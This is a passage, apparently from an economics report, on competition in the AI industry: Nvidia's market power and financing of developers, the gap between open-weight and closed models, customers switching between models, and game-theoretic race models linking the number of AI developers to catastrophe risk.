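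A real supplier would not leave developers with nothing after buying chips, because they could not pay to train their next models and would soon buy fewer chips. Nvidia's margins suggest that it has considerable power over prices, though they also reflect years of research that is not counted in the direct cost of a chip. According to Kress's figures in FactSet's transcript, Nvidia's revenue per gigawatt of data-centre capacity has risen from about $18 billion to $40 billion in two generations. Part of that increase reflects changes in what Nvidia sells, because the newer systems do far more work per gigawatt and include parts that customers used to buy elsewhere.

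Nvidia also has to decide who gets its chips. Kress said that customers' forecasts implied a doubling of sales in the financial year ending in January 2028, but that supply would allow growth of only about 70 per cent. Nvidia could therefore meet about 85 per cent of that demand, and the remaining orders would have to wait. Kress expected the shortage to last at least until the end of that year. A higher price could remove the queue, but it would also give large customers more reason to design their own chips.

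Buyers can secure chips by placing large orders in advance. Amazon's cloud business, for example, arranged in August to install another two million Nvidia processors by mid-2028. OpenAI and Anthropic mostly rent their compute, so they depend on the decisions of both Nvidia and the cloud companies that receive its chips. A shortage hurts new developers most, because they have neither a long record as customers nor the credit to order years ahead.

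### Foreclosure and investment in customers

A company that controls a scarce input can also keep it from rivals, which economists call foreclosure. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and manufacturing capacity rose from $279 billion in August 2026 (Peddie, *nvidia financial results for q226 fy27*) to $390 billion three months later (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). Tom's Hardware describes this buying as a strategy that denies rivals enough capacity at TSMC and other manufacturers.

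Nvidia's orders may harm rivals, but their size does not prove that Nvidia intends to exclude anyone. Kress said that Nvidia needed the supplies to build its next products, and a company that cannot meet its customers' demand has an obvious reason to buy all it can. Long-term orders also give suppliers the confidence to expand. The case that Nvidia is foreclosing rivals would be stronger if it reserved capacity and left it idle.

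Nvidia's exclusive contract at a SoftBank Energy campus in Ohio is clearer evidence of its market power. Nvidia has secured land, power and buildings there on the condition that the site hosts only Nvidia's systems. OpenAI will use the first 4.25 gigawatts, and it could not install another company's chips there even if they were better.

Nvidia also helps finance the campus, with credit support that could reach $105 billion, according to Peddie. Nvidia would receive about $170 billion in revenue from filling the first 4.25 gigawatts, at $40 billion per gigawatt, so it has a strong interest in seeing the site built. Kress told investors that Nvidia had put nearly $50 billion into frontier developers and would support the credit of a second, unnamed developer for nearly two gigawatts more.

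She acknowledged that "some will call this circular financing". If Nvidia invests $10 billion in a developer that spends it all on Nvidia's products, Nvidia recovers about $7.5 billion as gross profit and still owns the shares. In a shortage, however, such investments do little to raise Nvidia's total sales, because other customers would have bought the same chips. Nvidia may expect the shares to do well, and it may also want to keep developers on its platform while both OpenAI and Anthropic design their own chips. When an analyst raised that conflict on the August call, Jensen Huang, then chief executive, replied that many in-house chips suit only inference on one company's cloud, while Nvidia's handle every stage of the work and run anywhere.

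These investments help OpenAI and Anthropic keep up with Google, which can pay for data centres from its other businesses, but they also let a supplier influence which developers can grow. Nvidia expected developers that rely on its financial backing to bring in about a quarter of its sales in the following year. If one of them failed, Nvidia could lose a large customer and the value of its stake in the developer, and might have to honour its guarantees. Kress argued that other customers could take over the chips, which is plausible after a single failure but much less so in an industry-wide bust.

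Nvidia also helps smaller cloud companies. It promises to pay for part of a new data centre's capacity, which reassures lenders, and in return takes a share of the revenue above that guaranteed minimum, according to FactSet's transcript. Developers may gain from having more companies to rent from. CoreWeave, for example, built its business on Nvidia's chips.

### Partnerships with cloud companies

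Cloud companies invested in developers before Nvidia did so on a large scale. In January 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, OpenAI and Anthropic to provide information about their partnerships. A year later, its staff published a report on Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic.

The three cloud companies had together invested more than $20 billion. In return, they received some combination of shares in the developer, a part of its revenue and a say in some of its decisions. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investors' cloud services, so a cloud company could record part of its investment as sales, much as Nvidia can today. Some contracts also gave the investor access to the developer's technology and confidential business information.

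The Commission's staff had three main worries. The partnerships could make computing power and skilled engineers harder for other developers to get. They could make it expensive for OpenAI or Anthropic to move to another cloud, because software tuned for one company's chips and systems needs work before it runs well elsewhere. They could also give the cloud companies, which build models themselves, exclusive information about a competitor. The staff did not conclude that any of the partnerships broke the law.

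OpenAI and Anthropic have since gained more freedom to choose, because each now rents from several companies. A developer with several suppliers can move some of its work if one raises prices or cuts off access. But it cannot move quickly when every data centre is full or when it has already committed its money to long contracts.

### Losing an input

For many inputs, Akimitsu argues, losing the supply altogether is a much greater danger than paying more for it. The reason is that a price rise affects the cost of a product only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. With C for the cost of making one unit, p for the input's price and θ for its share of the cost, the relation is:

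∂ln C/∂ln p = θ

If an input accounts for 5 per cent of the cost, a 10 per cent rise in its price makes the product about 0.5 per cent more expensive. Suppose gallium is a thousandth of the cost of a chip. Even if its price rose tenfold and the maker could not use any less of it, the chip would cost only 0.9 per cent more. But without gallium, the maker could not produce the chip.

China has already used this kind of control, requiring export licences for gallium from 2023 and banning exports to the United States in 2024. But Akimitsu also shows that other countries have gallium they could recover. Gallium is a by-product of refining aluminium ore, and Western refineries process about a third of the world's alumina while recovering almost none of the gallium in it. Producers in Germany, Hungary and Kazakhstan stopped production when cheaper Chinese gallium arrived. They could restart, or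 others could begin, given a few years and some assurance that China would not undercut them.

Accelerators make up a large part of a developer's costs. Akimitsu cites an Epoch AI estimate that servers account for 60 per cent of the total cost of owning a large AI data centre. At that share, a 25 per cent rise in server prices would add 15 per cent to the cost of compute. Developers therefore have to worry about the price and supply of Nvidia's systems.

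Kress expected higher memory prices to help push Nvidia's gross margin down from 75 per cent to between 71 and 72 per cent by the quarter ending in January 2027. Nvidia planned to raise its own prices in the following quarter, which would pass at least part of the added cost on to cloud companies and developers.

A halt in production at TSMC would stop the growth on which AI developers have based their plans and borrowing, although existing systems could keep running on the chips already in data centres. The companies with the most chips at that moment would gain an advantage over everyone else, and newcomers would have almost no way to enter the market.

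### In-house chips and powerful buyers

Nvidia's largest customers are also the companies best able to do without it. Epoch AI estimates that Google held more AI compute than any other company at the end of 2025, mainly because of its own TPUs. Amazon makes its Trainium chips in large numbers, while Microsoft's and Meta's programmes are much smaller. In-house chips could also limit what Nvidia charges everyone else. In the earlier example, if developers could buy an equally good chip for $45, Nvidia could not charge $60. At $45, the number of customers would rise from 40 million to 55 million, and the supplier's profit would fall from $1,600 million to $1,375 million.

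Google's and Amazon's own chips have only partly replaced Nvidia's so far. Epoch AI estimates that each company still accounted for about 9 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025. Many cloud customers ask for Nvidia's chips, and one industry analyst said that Google could not get enough TPUs and had to buy Nvidia's processors instead. A developer that switches to TPUs or Trainium chips avoids Nvidia's prices but still depends on two chokepoints in the supply chain, TSMC's factories and high-bandwidth memory. Using TPUs also makes Anthropic more dependent on Google, one of its main competitors.

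Large buyers have another source of power, because a supplier cannot easily do without them. Epoch AI estimates that Microsoft accounted for about 21 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in 2025 and Meta for about 13 per cent. Together with Google, Amazon and Oracle, they accounted for more than 55 per cent. These figures are rough because the companies rarely disclose what they buy. Epoch AI combined analysts' estimates with Nvidia's statements and the companies' spending on equipment, and it assumes that the hyperscalers pay less per chip than other customers.

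The index doesn't account for this kind of bargaining or show where the profits go. Gallium has a higher index than packaging or memory, yet even at $1,000 a kilogram, the world's 2025 output would have been worth about $900 million. Nvidia now takes in nearly $1.3 billion a day. Since entry is not easy at any of the hardware chokepoints, powerful buyers would have to do most to restrain prices.

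The bargaining power of large chip buyers depends on the shortage. Microsoft gains little by threatening to buy fewer chips while other customers are waiting to buy them, but the threat would matter a great deal if supply caught up with demand. Even then, the cloud companies would benefit first. OpenAI and Anthropic would pay less only if competition forced the cloud companies to pass on the savings.

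## The case that the market for AI models stays open to rivals

Dependence on Nvidia and TSMC does not protect any one developer from its rivals, because they rely on the same suppliers. To stay ahead for good, a developer would need an advantage that rivals could not copy, buy or gain with time, and so far nobody has kept one for long. Market shares at a single moment show little about whether a lead will last. *Measuring Dynamic Competition in Digital Markets* (Aoki, 2026) proposes also tracking how easily firms enter and grow, how much their positions shift, how easily customers switch and who can get scarce inputs.

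### How followers catch up

A given level of capability becomes cheaper to reach as chips improve and researchers find more efficient training methods. If the cost falls by two-thirds each year, a model that cost its developer $900 million would cost a follower $300 million a year later and $100 million the year after that. But at the same rate, a developer four months behind would save only about 30 per cent, so falling costs cannot fully explain how companies with far less compute have stayed within months of the leaders.

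Followers can also learn from the leader's model through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to give similar answers. This replaces work that would require paid experts or long experiments. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, accuses Chinese developers of using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to collect answers from American models. US security agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers did so on an industrial scale, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026).

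American developers strengthened their defences against distillation in 2026. Chinese developers then released little of note for about two months, which some observers took as proof that they had depended on it. The DoNews commentary *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* treats Moonshot's October release of Kimi K3.1 Pro as a sign of recovery. The release counts against the claim that Chinese progress would stop without distillation. But Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on its July model, Kimi K3, so it may still have benefited from answers collected earlier from American models, if Moonshot collected any. Developers also cannot distil a model that its owner keeps private.

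Staff and ideas move between companies too. Korinek and Vipra recount that former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and that one of its models briefly led the best-known public ranking in March 2024. Google researchers invented and published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI bet on such models first and Google had to catch up.

### xAI and DeepSeek

The standard example of fast entry is Elon Musk's xAI, which reached the top three of that ranking within 17 months. In November 2024 its Grok-2 model scored 1,290, against 1,340 for OpenAI's best. The ranking is based on people choosing the better of two models' answers, and with a gap of that size they would choose OpenAI's only about 57 per cent of the time. But Musk had a fortune and a social network to draw on, so few others could have entered the same way.

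DeepSeek, an affiliate of a Chinese hedge fund, appeared to need much less money. On 20 January 2025 it released R1, an open-weight model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematical and scientific reasoning. DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens, about 4% of the price of OpenAI's o1-preview. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) cites an estimate of $5.6 million for training the base model and $294,000 for later training in reasoning. By comparison, estimates were $79 million for GPT-4 and $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra. The DeepSeek figures came mostly from the company itself, and analysts later doubted them. They also left out earlier research and experiments, which usually cost more than the final training run.

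Nvidia's shares fell 17 per cent between 24 and 27 January as investors concluded that AI might need fewer chips than they had thought. Over the next 18 months, however, demand for AI chips did not decline. Use of open-weight models rose sharply, but use of closed models also grew.

Investors reacted differently when Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026. The model was close to the frontier but not especially cheap, and Nvidia's shares fell only 4.6 per cent. Shares in other Chinese developers fell most, with Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) down 35 per cent and MiniMax down 17 per cent. Other news affected share prices on the same days, so these figures are only suggestive. Taboga's explanation is that a new rival does most harm to companies that sell little besides models, while Google or Alibaba can still earn money from cloud services and other products. If so, strong open-weight models could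 reduce the number of independent developers even as they lower model prices.

### Switching and prices

Most developers offer their models through similar programming interfaces, so a customer can often replace one with another by changing a few lines of code. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) followed three model releases on OpenRouter in early 2025. Customers adopted each new model quickly, and its use levelled off within a few weeks. The four popular apps Fradkin examined all used several models at once.

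A company that uses several models can pay for the best one only when it needs it. DoorDash, the food-delivery company, has an AI code-review system that sends simpler reviews to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 and harder ones to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. According to ComplexDiscovery, DoorDash said that in its own tests this pair did better and cost less than the two Anthropic models it had been using.

The alternative of a cheap open-weight model limits what the leader can charge. Suppose a job is worth V to a customer when the leading model does it and W when an open-weight model does it. Any cloud company can run the open-weight model, so competition keeps its price near the running cost, c. The customer gains W − c by choosing it, and the most the leader can charge is therefore:

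p = c + (V − W)

For a routine summary, V might be $1.00, W $0.95 and c $0.05. The leader can then charge no more than 10 cents, and the customer keeps at least 90 cents of the value. For a difficult software bug, V might be $100 and W only $50, so the leader could charge about $50.

Prices for AI models vary widely. In July 2026, about 750,000 words of output cost $50 from Claude Fable, $15 from Kimi K3 and 87 cents from DeepSeek's V4-Pro, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *maxxing puts OpenAI and Anthropic IPOs at risk* (2026). The coding company Cursor estimated that building a web browser from scratch would cost just over $10,000 using only OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but $1,339 using Cursor's own model together with one of Anthropic's.

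Customers do not always choose the cheapest adequate model, though. In Fradkin's data, Claude 3.7 Sonnet cost more than twice as much as Gemini 2.5 Pro and scored lower on a coding test, yet customers used it more. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, customers switched to it mainly from Anthropic's previous model, and use of competing models showed no obvious drop. Fradkin suggests that Claude may have had a stronger brand, better links with coding tools, or qualities that tests don't measure. Any of these would raise V in the formula and let Anthropic charge more. OpenRouter's customers are not typical, however, and most people probably switch less readily.

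### How far open-weight models trail

Moonshot began selling access to Kimi K3.1 Pro on 23 October 2026, at half the price of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and released the model's weights on 4 November. K3.1 Pro scored 55 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, second only to Opus 5.5 at 58 (Willison, *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). The best earlier open-weight model had been 12 points behind. By 4 December the gap was back to 11 or 12 points (EconoTimes, *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level*, 2026). American developers had released stronger models by then, though the tests in the index also change from time to time.

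Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap in days, using a different Artificial Analysis index designed for comparisons over time. For each open-weight model, Raschka found the first publicly available closed model that scored at least as high and counted the days between the two releases.

| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
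| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. On 3 December the best open-weight model was still K3.1 Pro, which was 93 days behind. The best American one, Ergo, was 177 days behind.

Other measures give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January 2026. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see in advance. Some open-weight developers may therefore be tuning their models to well-known tests.

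Results from everyday use also suggest a larger gap. Agent Arena ranks models by how well they complete long tasks for real users, based on signs such as complaints, corrections and failed commands. K3.1 Pro ranked first among open-weight models but only thirteenth overall, according to the Chinese news report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026). A lag of three months is therefore probably close to the minimum.

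### Chinese models in American companies

Many American companies accept that lag in return for a lower price. The House committees spent seven months examining why, using Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, as their main examples. Airbnb uses customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models in customer service, including in an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day. Anysphere built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a Moonshot model. Bot Mutiny reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 per cent of downloads over a year from the leading site for open-weight models.

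DoorDash told the committees that it could replace Chinese models almost immediately in most cases, but that one model built into a larger system might take up to six months to replace. Switching is easy while a model does a separate job, but becomes harder once engineers have built other software around its particular behavior.

The committees' chairmen see this adoption as a security risk and compare it with the spread of Huawei's telecoms equipment, which Congress later had to pay $5 billion to remove. *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the chairmen want to ban Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They also want an American programme to build open-weight models. A wider ban without good replacements would remove much of the price competition American developers now face, and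 the highest-ranked American open-weight model was only tenth in the ranking the committees consulted.

### Chips, running costs and withheld weights

Open-weight developers need the same scarce chips as everyone else. After releasing Kimi K3, Moonshot temporarily had to stop accepting new subscribers because it could not serve them all. K3 was also slower than the closed models that Taboga compares it with, producing about 33 tokens a second, compared with 73 for Claude Fable 5.

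Customers can run an open-weight model themselves or pay another company to do it, but even a free model needs expensive hardware. K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, and a heavily compressed copy takes about 1.4 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes 18 of them just to hold that copy. Part of what customers save by avoiding a closed developer's prices therefore goes to Nvidia and the cloud companies.

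Some open-weight models are not cheap to run. Kimi K3 used about twice as many tokens as a typical model to complete Artificial Analysis's tests. The tests cost $2,437 with K3 and $3,443 with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, but only $640 with Grok 4.5, a closed model that was slightly less capable than K3.

It is also unclear who will keep paying to develop models that others can use for free. Airbnb and DoorDash had not paid any Chinese developer for the models they downloaded. Meta could afford to give its Llama models away because it earned its money from advertising. According to the House committees, leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and depend partly on state funds and subsidised compute.

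Some developers of open models are becoming more restrictive. Alibaba, which gives away many of its Qwen models, did not release the weights of its flagship Qwen3-Max. Some new Chinese licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and the Chinese government has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the best models. Customers can keep the weights they have already downloaded, but without new releases those models would do less and less to hold down the leaders' prices.

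### What a lead of a few months is worth

In a memo leaked in May 2023, a senior Google engineer claimed that neither Google nor OpenAI had any significant barriers against new competitors. Vipra and Korinek (2023), in *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, thought that the market for the most capable models tended towards natural monopoly because of high fixed costs and scarce inputs, but expected intense competition among less capable models.

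The second half of that prediction has held up well, as the low prices and DoorDash's choice of models show. Several developers still compete at the frontier, so the tendency towards monopoly has not yet prevailed. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert expects open-weight models to take a growing share of repetitive work, while closed developers may be able to pull ahead by training directly on feedback from their users (*My bets on open models, mid-2026*, Interconnects, 2026).

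A three-month lag hardly matters to a company that wants its support calls summarised, but it could matter a great deal to a developer that uses its models to build their successors. Suppose the amount of research a developer's models can do in a day doubles every year. A developer three months ahead can then do about 19 per cent more than its rival. If the amount doubles every month instead, the same lead lets it do eight times as much as its rival.

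Faster progress does not by itself lengthen the lag. A follower with equal resources would go through the same stages three months later, speeding up as the leader did. But the leader could do far more than the follower at any given moment, and it might use that advantage to secure chips or customers before the follower caught up. A follower with less compute would also take longer to complete each stage, so its lag would grow.

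Anthropic does seem to be improving its models faster than before. Bot Mutiny reports that METR, which evaluates AI models, estimated that the pace had about doubled, although Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. At double the pace, a three-month lead represents as much progress as a six-month lead used to.

Even so, Lambert was surprised that closed developers' much greater compute had not widened their lead by mid-2026, according to a summary by 4o4-ai. That is good evidence against a runaway leader so far, but it covers only publicly available models. As Raschka points out, developers may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. A developer that kept its best model for its own research would give up sales, but its rivals could not distil that model or easily tell how far behind they were.

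## The case that fewer developers would compete more safely

A developer that fears falling behind has a reason to hurry, even if it believes hurrying is dangerous. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which describes each company as under intense competitive pressure not to slow down alone.

The earlier example of developers A and B shows how such pressure can leave both worse off, but with only two players it cannot show whether a third would add to the danger. Several mathematical models vary the number of competitors. In most of them, a single developer is safest and the danger grows as rivals join. This result is the main theoretical argument for preferring a concentrated industry.

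### A race to build the first powerful AI

The best-known model comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which began as a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. In the model, N teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the race ends as soon as one succeeds.

Each team has a capability c, which is a random number between 0 and μ, and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works properly with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. The other teams' precautions make no difference, because their AIs are never finished.

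The value of μ determines how much capability matters. When μ is large, the teams usually differ so much in capability that taking fewer precautions changes little. When μ is small, a team can easily overtake a more capable rival by taking fewer precautions.

A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures the enmity between teams. A team doesn't mind who wins if e is 0, but considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

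In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Armstrong and his co-authors thought this was close to the state of AI research at the time, since groups knew their own resources but not how hard the problem was. In this case, all the teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/N chance of winning.

Suppose one team lowers its safety by a small amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s − s(1 − e), or se, so the team gains:

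ε × se/μ

But the team might have won anyway, with probability 1/N, and its AI would now be more dangerous by ε. The expected loss is:

ε × 1/N

The teams are in equilibrium when the gain equals the loss, which gives:

s = μ/(eN)

If this comes to 1 or more, they take every precaution. Otherwise the probability of disaster is 1 − μ/(eN).

The number of teams matters because a team suffers from its own carelessness only if it wins. With more rivals, it wins less often but gains the same advantage from skipping a precaution. If μ is 2 and the enmity between teams, e, is 1, two teams take every precaution, three teams run a 33 per cent risk of disaster, and five run a 60 per cent risk. Halving e would reduce the five teams' risk to 20 per cent.

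Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones gamble to make up for their weakness. If all the capabilities are public, the strongest team always wins, but it has to take fewer precautions when the second team is close behind. With μ at 2 and e at 1, the formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
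|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Ignorance is always safer than private or public knowledge. Public knowledge is usually the most dangerous, but it can be safer than private knowledge when skill and enmity both matter little.

The rule that more teams mean more danger has an exception. When teams know only their own capability, and capability matters greatly, strong teams have no need to take risks. Adding teams then makes a weak team that took risks less likely to win. With μ at 5 and e at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 per cent with two teams to 1.3 per cent with five.

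Frontier developers today can test one another's released models, though they know less about the models that rivals keep private. They therefore seem closer to the case of public knowledge, in which extra teams always add danger. Armstrong and colleagues advised encouraging teams to merge, and thought splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations.

In the model, only one team wins and each team decides only once, so no team can respond to what another does. Real developers can watch their rivals and adjust. In dynamic models such as the one in *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), rivals may hold back if they can see each other stop.

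### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Chips and engineers that a developer uses to go faster are not available for safety work. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models this tradeoff for firms racing to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, the industry has a fixed pool of resources, so each firm has less when more firms take part.

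According to the seminar abstract for an earlier version, *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), firms in the model finish at random times, and spending more on speed makes a firm more likely to finish first. The danger depends on how much the winner spent on speed compared with safety. A catastrophe harms every firm, but if there is none, the winner takes a prize.

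A new competitor gives each existing firm less influence over who wins, which weakens its reason to hurry. But it also makes each firm less likely to win, and because a firm is harmed by its own haste only if it wins, it has less reason to be careful. The second effect is larger, so firms devote a larger share of their resources to speed, and the whole industry moves faster and less safely.

A small example with invented numbers shows how this works. Let the prize be worth 100 and let a catastrophe cost every firm 100. Firm i spends a share xᵢ of its resources on speed and the rest on safety. The firms are equally large, so its chance of finishing first is xᵢ divided by the sum of all the shares. If it does finish first, the probability of catastrophe is also xᵢ. Its expected payoff is then:

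100 × [xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) − (x₁² + x₂² + … + x_N²)] / (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N)

The term xᵢ(1 − xᵢ) represents finishing first without a catastrophe. The squares represent a catastrophe caused by any of the firms, including firm i. When every firm makes its best choice given what the others do, they all choose:

x = (N − 1)/(3N − 1)

| Number of firms | Share spent on speed | Risk of catastrophe | Expected payoff per firm |
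|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 20% | 20 |
| 3 | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| 4 | 27% | 27% | −9 |
| 5 | 29% | 29% | −14 |

With three firms, each firm's expected gain from winning the race to AGI exactly equals its expected loss from catastrophe. With four or more, every firm would be better off if nobody built AGI, but they all keep racing. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues call the number of firms at which this happens the critical market size.

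A firm that left the race would still be exposed to the danger. If one of the four dropped out, the other three would still run a 25 per cent risk of catastrophe, and the firm that left would expect to lose 25 instead of 9 because it would have given up its chance of the prize. Dziuda, quoted in UChicago Harris (2026), gives the same explanation, which could explain why AI executives who warn about the technology still invest billions in it. In another model, from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), firms also race at an expected loss when the winner takes a large prize and those who come later get little.

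Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but the effect on safety depends on the number of firms. Suppose the firms in the example also discount the future, so they want gains soon and losses late. With fewer than three firms, AGI is worth having, and firms that are short of resources neglect safety to get it sooner. Extra resources reduce their need to do this. With more than three firms, each would like to postpone AGI. A firm can usefully delay it by slowing down when resources are scarce, but when they are plentiful, AGI will arrive soon whatever one firm does.

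In the example, the risk is close to 25 per cent for any number of firms when resources are extremely scarce. As resources grow, the risk falls towards 20 per cent with two firms and rises towards 27 per cent with four. Making compute scarcer or more expensive could therefore increase the danger in a market with very few developers. Dziuda told UChicago Harris that the answer could be to limit the number of competitors and then support those that remain, so that they can pursue both safety and progress.

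The assumption of a fixed pool fits the chip shortage of 2026 fairly well. When Nvidia cannot fill all its orders, any chips a new developer buys are unavailable to other developers. The assumption weakens over several years, because a newcomer's money can help pay for more factories and power plants. A new developer might also bring in investors who would not have backed an existing one.

### What a month of delay is worth

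Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, drops the fixed pool and gives each lab its own compute, all of which it keeps when another lab enters. The model covers a takeoff period that begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field.

In Gan's model, each lab uses a constant share of its compute for capability research, 5 per cent for safety research and the rest for serving customers. A lab that uses half its compute for capability research gets through the takeoff period in 18 months. A smaller share lengthens the period and gives safety researchers more time to learn before the most dangerous models arrive, but the lab also keeps using its existing, imperfect models for longer. With Gan's numbers, the benefit of learning usually outweighs this drawback.

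A lab's payoff is:

U = exp(−H) × exp(−rT) × (Πp + B)

exp means e (about 2.718) raised to the power in brackets. H is the total hazard that the labs build up over the takeoff period, and exp(−H) is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe. If H is 1.39, that probability is 25 per cent. T is the number of months the lab takes, and r is the rate at which it discounts later income. Every lab that survives is worth B, and the one that wins commercial leadership gets a further prize Π. The lab's chance of winning it is p.

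The chance p depends on who arrives first. Each month of head start multiplies a lab's odds against a rival by exp(κ), so a lead matters more when κ is larger. With κ at 0.075, a one-month lead improves the odds by about 8 per cent, and a one-year lead multiplies them by 2.5.

Suppose N identical labs are moving at the same speed, and one considers arriving a month later. Let V be the amount by which H would fall if every lab took the extra month. Each lab produces one Nth of the hazard, so if only one lab delays, H falls by V/N, and that lab's payoff rises by a proportion V/N.

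The delay also lowers the lab's payoff in two ways. Discounting reduces it by a proportion r. The lab's chance of winning the prize also falls by κ(N − 1)/N². Since the lab's total expected value is Π/N + B, this reduces the payoff by a proportion κ(N − 1)π/N, where π = Π/(Π + NB) is the prize's share of the industry's total value.

In equilibrium, the benefit of another month equals its cost:

V/N = r + κ(N − 1)π/N

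Multiplying both sides by N gives Gan's condition:

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

A lab will accept another month of delay only if V is at least as high as the right-hand side. The term Nr is larger than r because a lab ignores the benefit its delay brings to others, the hazard externality from the earlier two-developer example. The term κ(N − 1)π arises because a lab that delays gives its rivals a better chance at the prize.

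Gan's main case has three labs, with r at 0.25 per cent a month, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5. Let B be 1, which makes Π equal to 3. Each lab has a one-third chance of the prize and an expected value of 2. A month's delay reduces its chance by 0.075 × 2/9, or about 1.7 percentage points. That costs it 0.05, which is 2.5 per cent of its value. Discounting brings the total cost to 2.75 per cent. But the lab's delay removes only a third of V, so V would have to be three times 2.75 per cent, or 8.25 per cent. The formula gives the same result:

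V = 3 × 0.25% + 0.075 × 2 × 0.5 = 0.75% + 7.5% = 8.25%

A common rule would put the same limit on research at every lab. If all the labs arrive a month later, none loses ground to another, and together they get the full reduction in hazard. They lose only through discounting, so the hurdle for accepting the delay falls to 0.25 per cent, a thirty-third of what it was.

Adding labs raises the hurdle, and in Gan's main case a higher hurdle means faster research. Each new lab also adds its own B, which reduces the prize's share of industry value, but the effect of the extra rivals more than offsets that reduction.

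| | Hurdle (% a month) | Compute used for capability research | Takeoff period (months) | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Two labs | 5.0 | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three labs | 8.3 | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five labs | 10.6 or more | 95% | 15 | 81% |

The risk is the same with four labs as with five because both groups reach the maximum of 95 per cent. Once the labs have stopped serving customers, they have nothing left to move into capability research.

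These probabilities follow from the scenario Gan chose and are not forecasts. The figures of 75 per cent, 18 months and three labs come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan assumed that racing labs use half their compute for capability research, and set κ to the value that produces this split. The 75 per cent risk with three labs is therefore an input to the model, which estimates how that risk would change with a different number of labs or with a common rule.

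The value of κ matters about as much as the number of labs. If κ were half as large, three labs would run a 49 per cent risk, slightly lower than the risk with two labs at the original value. If κ were twice as large, the risk with three labs would be 81 per cent. Gan points out that arriving first is less decisive if customers can move to a later model. DoorDash's ease in replacing most of its models suggests that κ is low for routine work. A lead could matter much more for AI that does research.

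Gan's comparison of three labs with two also doesn't predict the effect of a merger, because the third lab's compute disappears from the model along with the lab. A merged company would own both sets of chips and might move faster than either lab did before. The model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues represents a merger better, because its pool of resources is fixed and the remaining firms share all of it.

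### Changing the assumptions

The main case assumes that each lab's share of the hazard shrinks as others enter. At a given research share, ten labs would be no more dangerous than two. Gan also tried the opposite assumption, fixing each lab's hazard at a third of the original total however many labs there are. The hurdle becomes:

V = 3r + 3κ(1 − 1/N)π

This comes to 7.5 per cent with two labs, 8.25 per cent with three, 8.0 per cent with four and 7.5 per cent with five. More competition therefore does not always make each lab race harder. Each lab would go at the same pace with four rivals as with one, but five labs together would produce two and a half times as much hazard as two. In Gan's calculations for one to five labs, the total risk still rises with each added lab.

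The better assumption depends on where the danger comes from. If labs use similar methods and their models share the same hidden flaws, a fifth lab may add little risk to that already created by the other four. But if each training run could go wrong in its own way, every new lab adds another chance of catastrophe.

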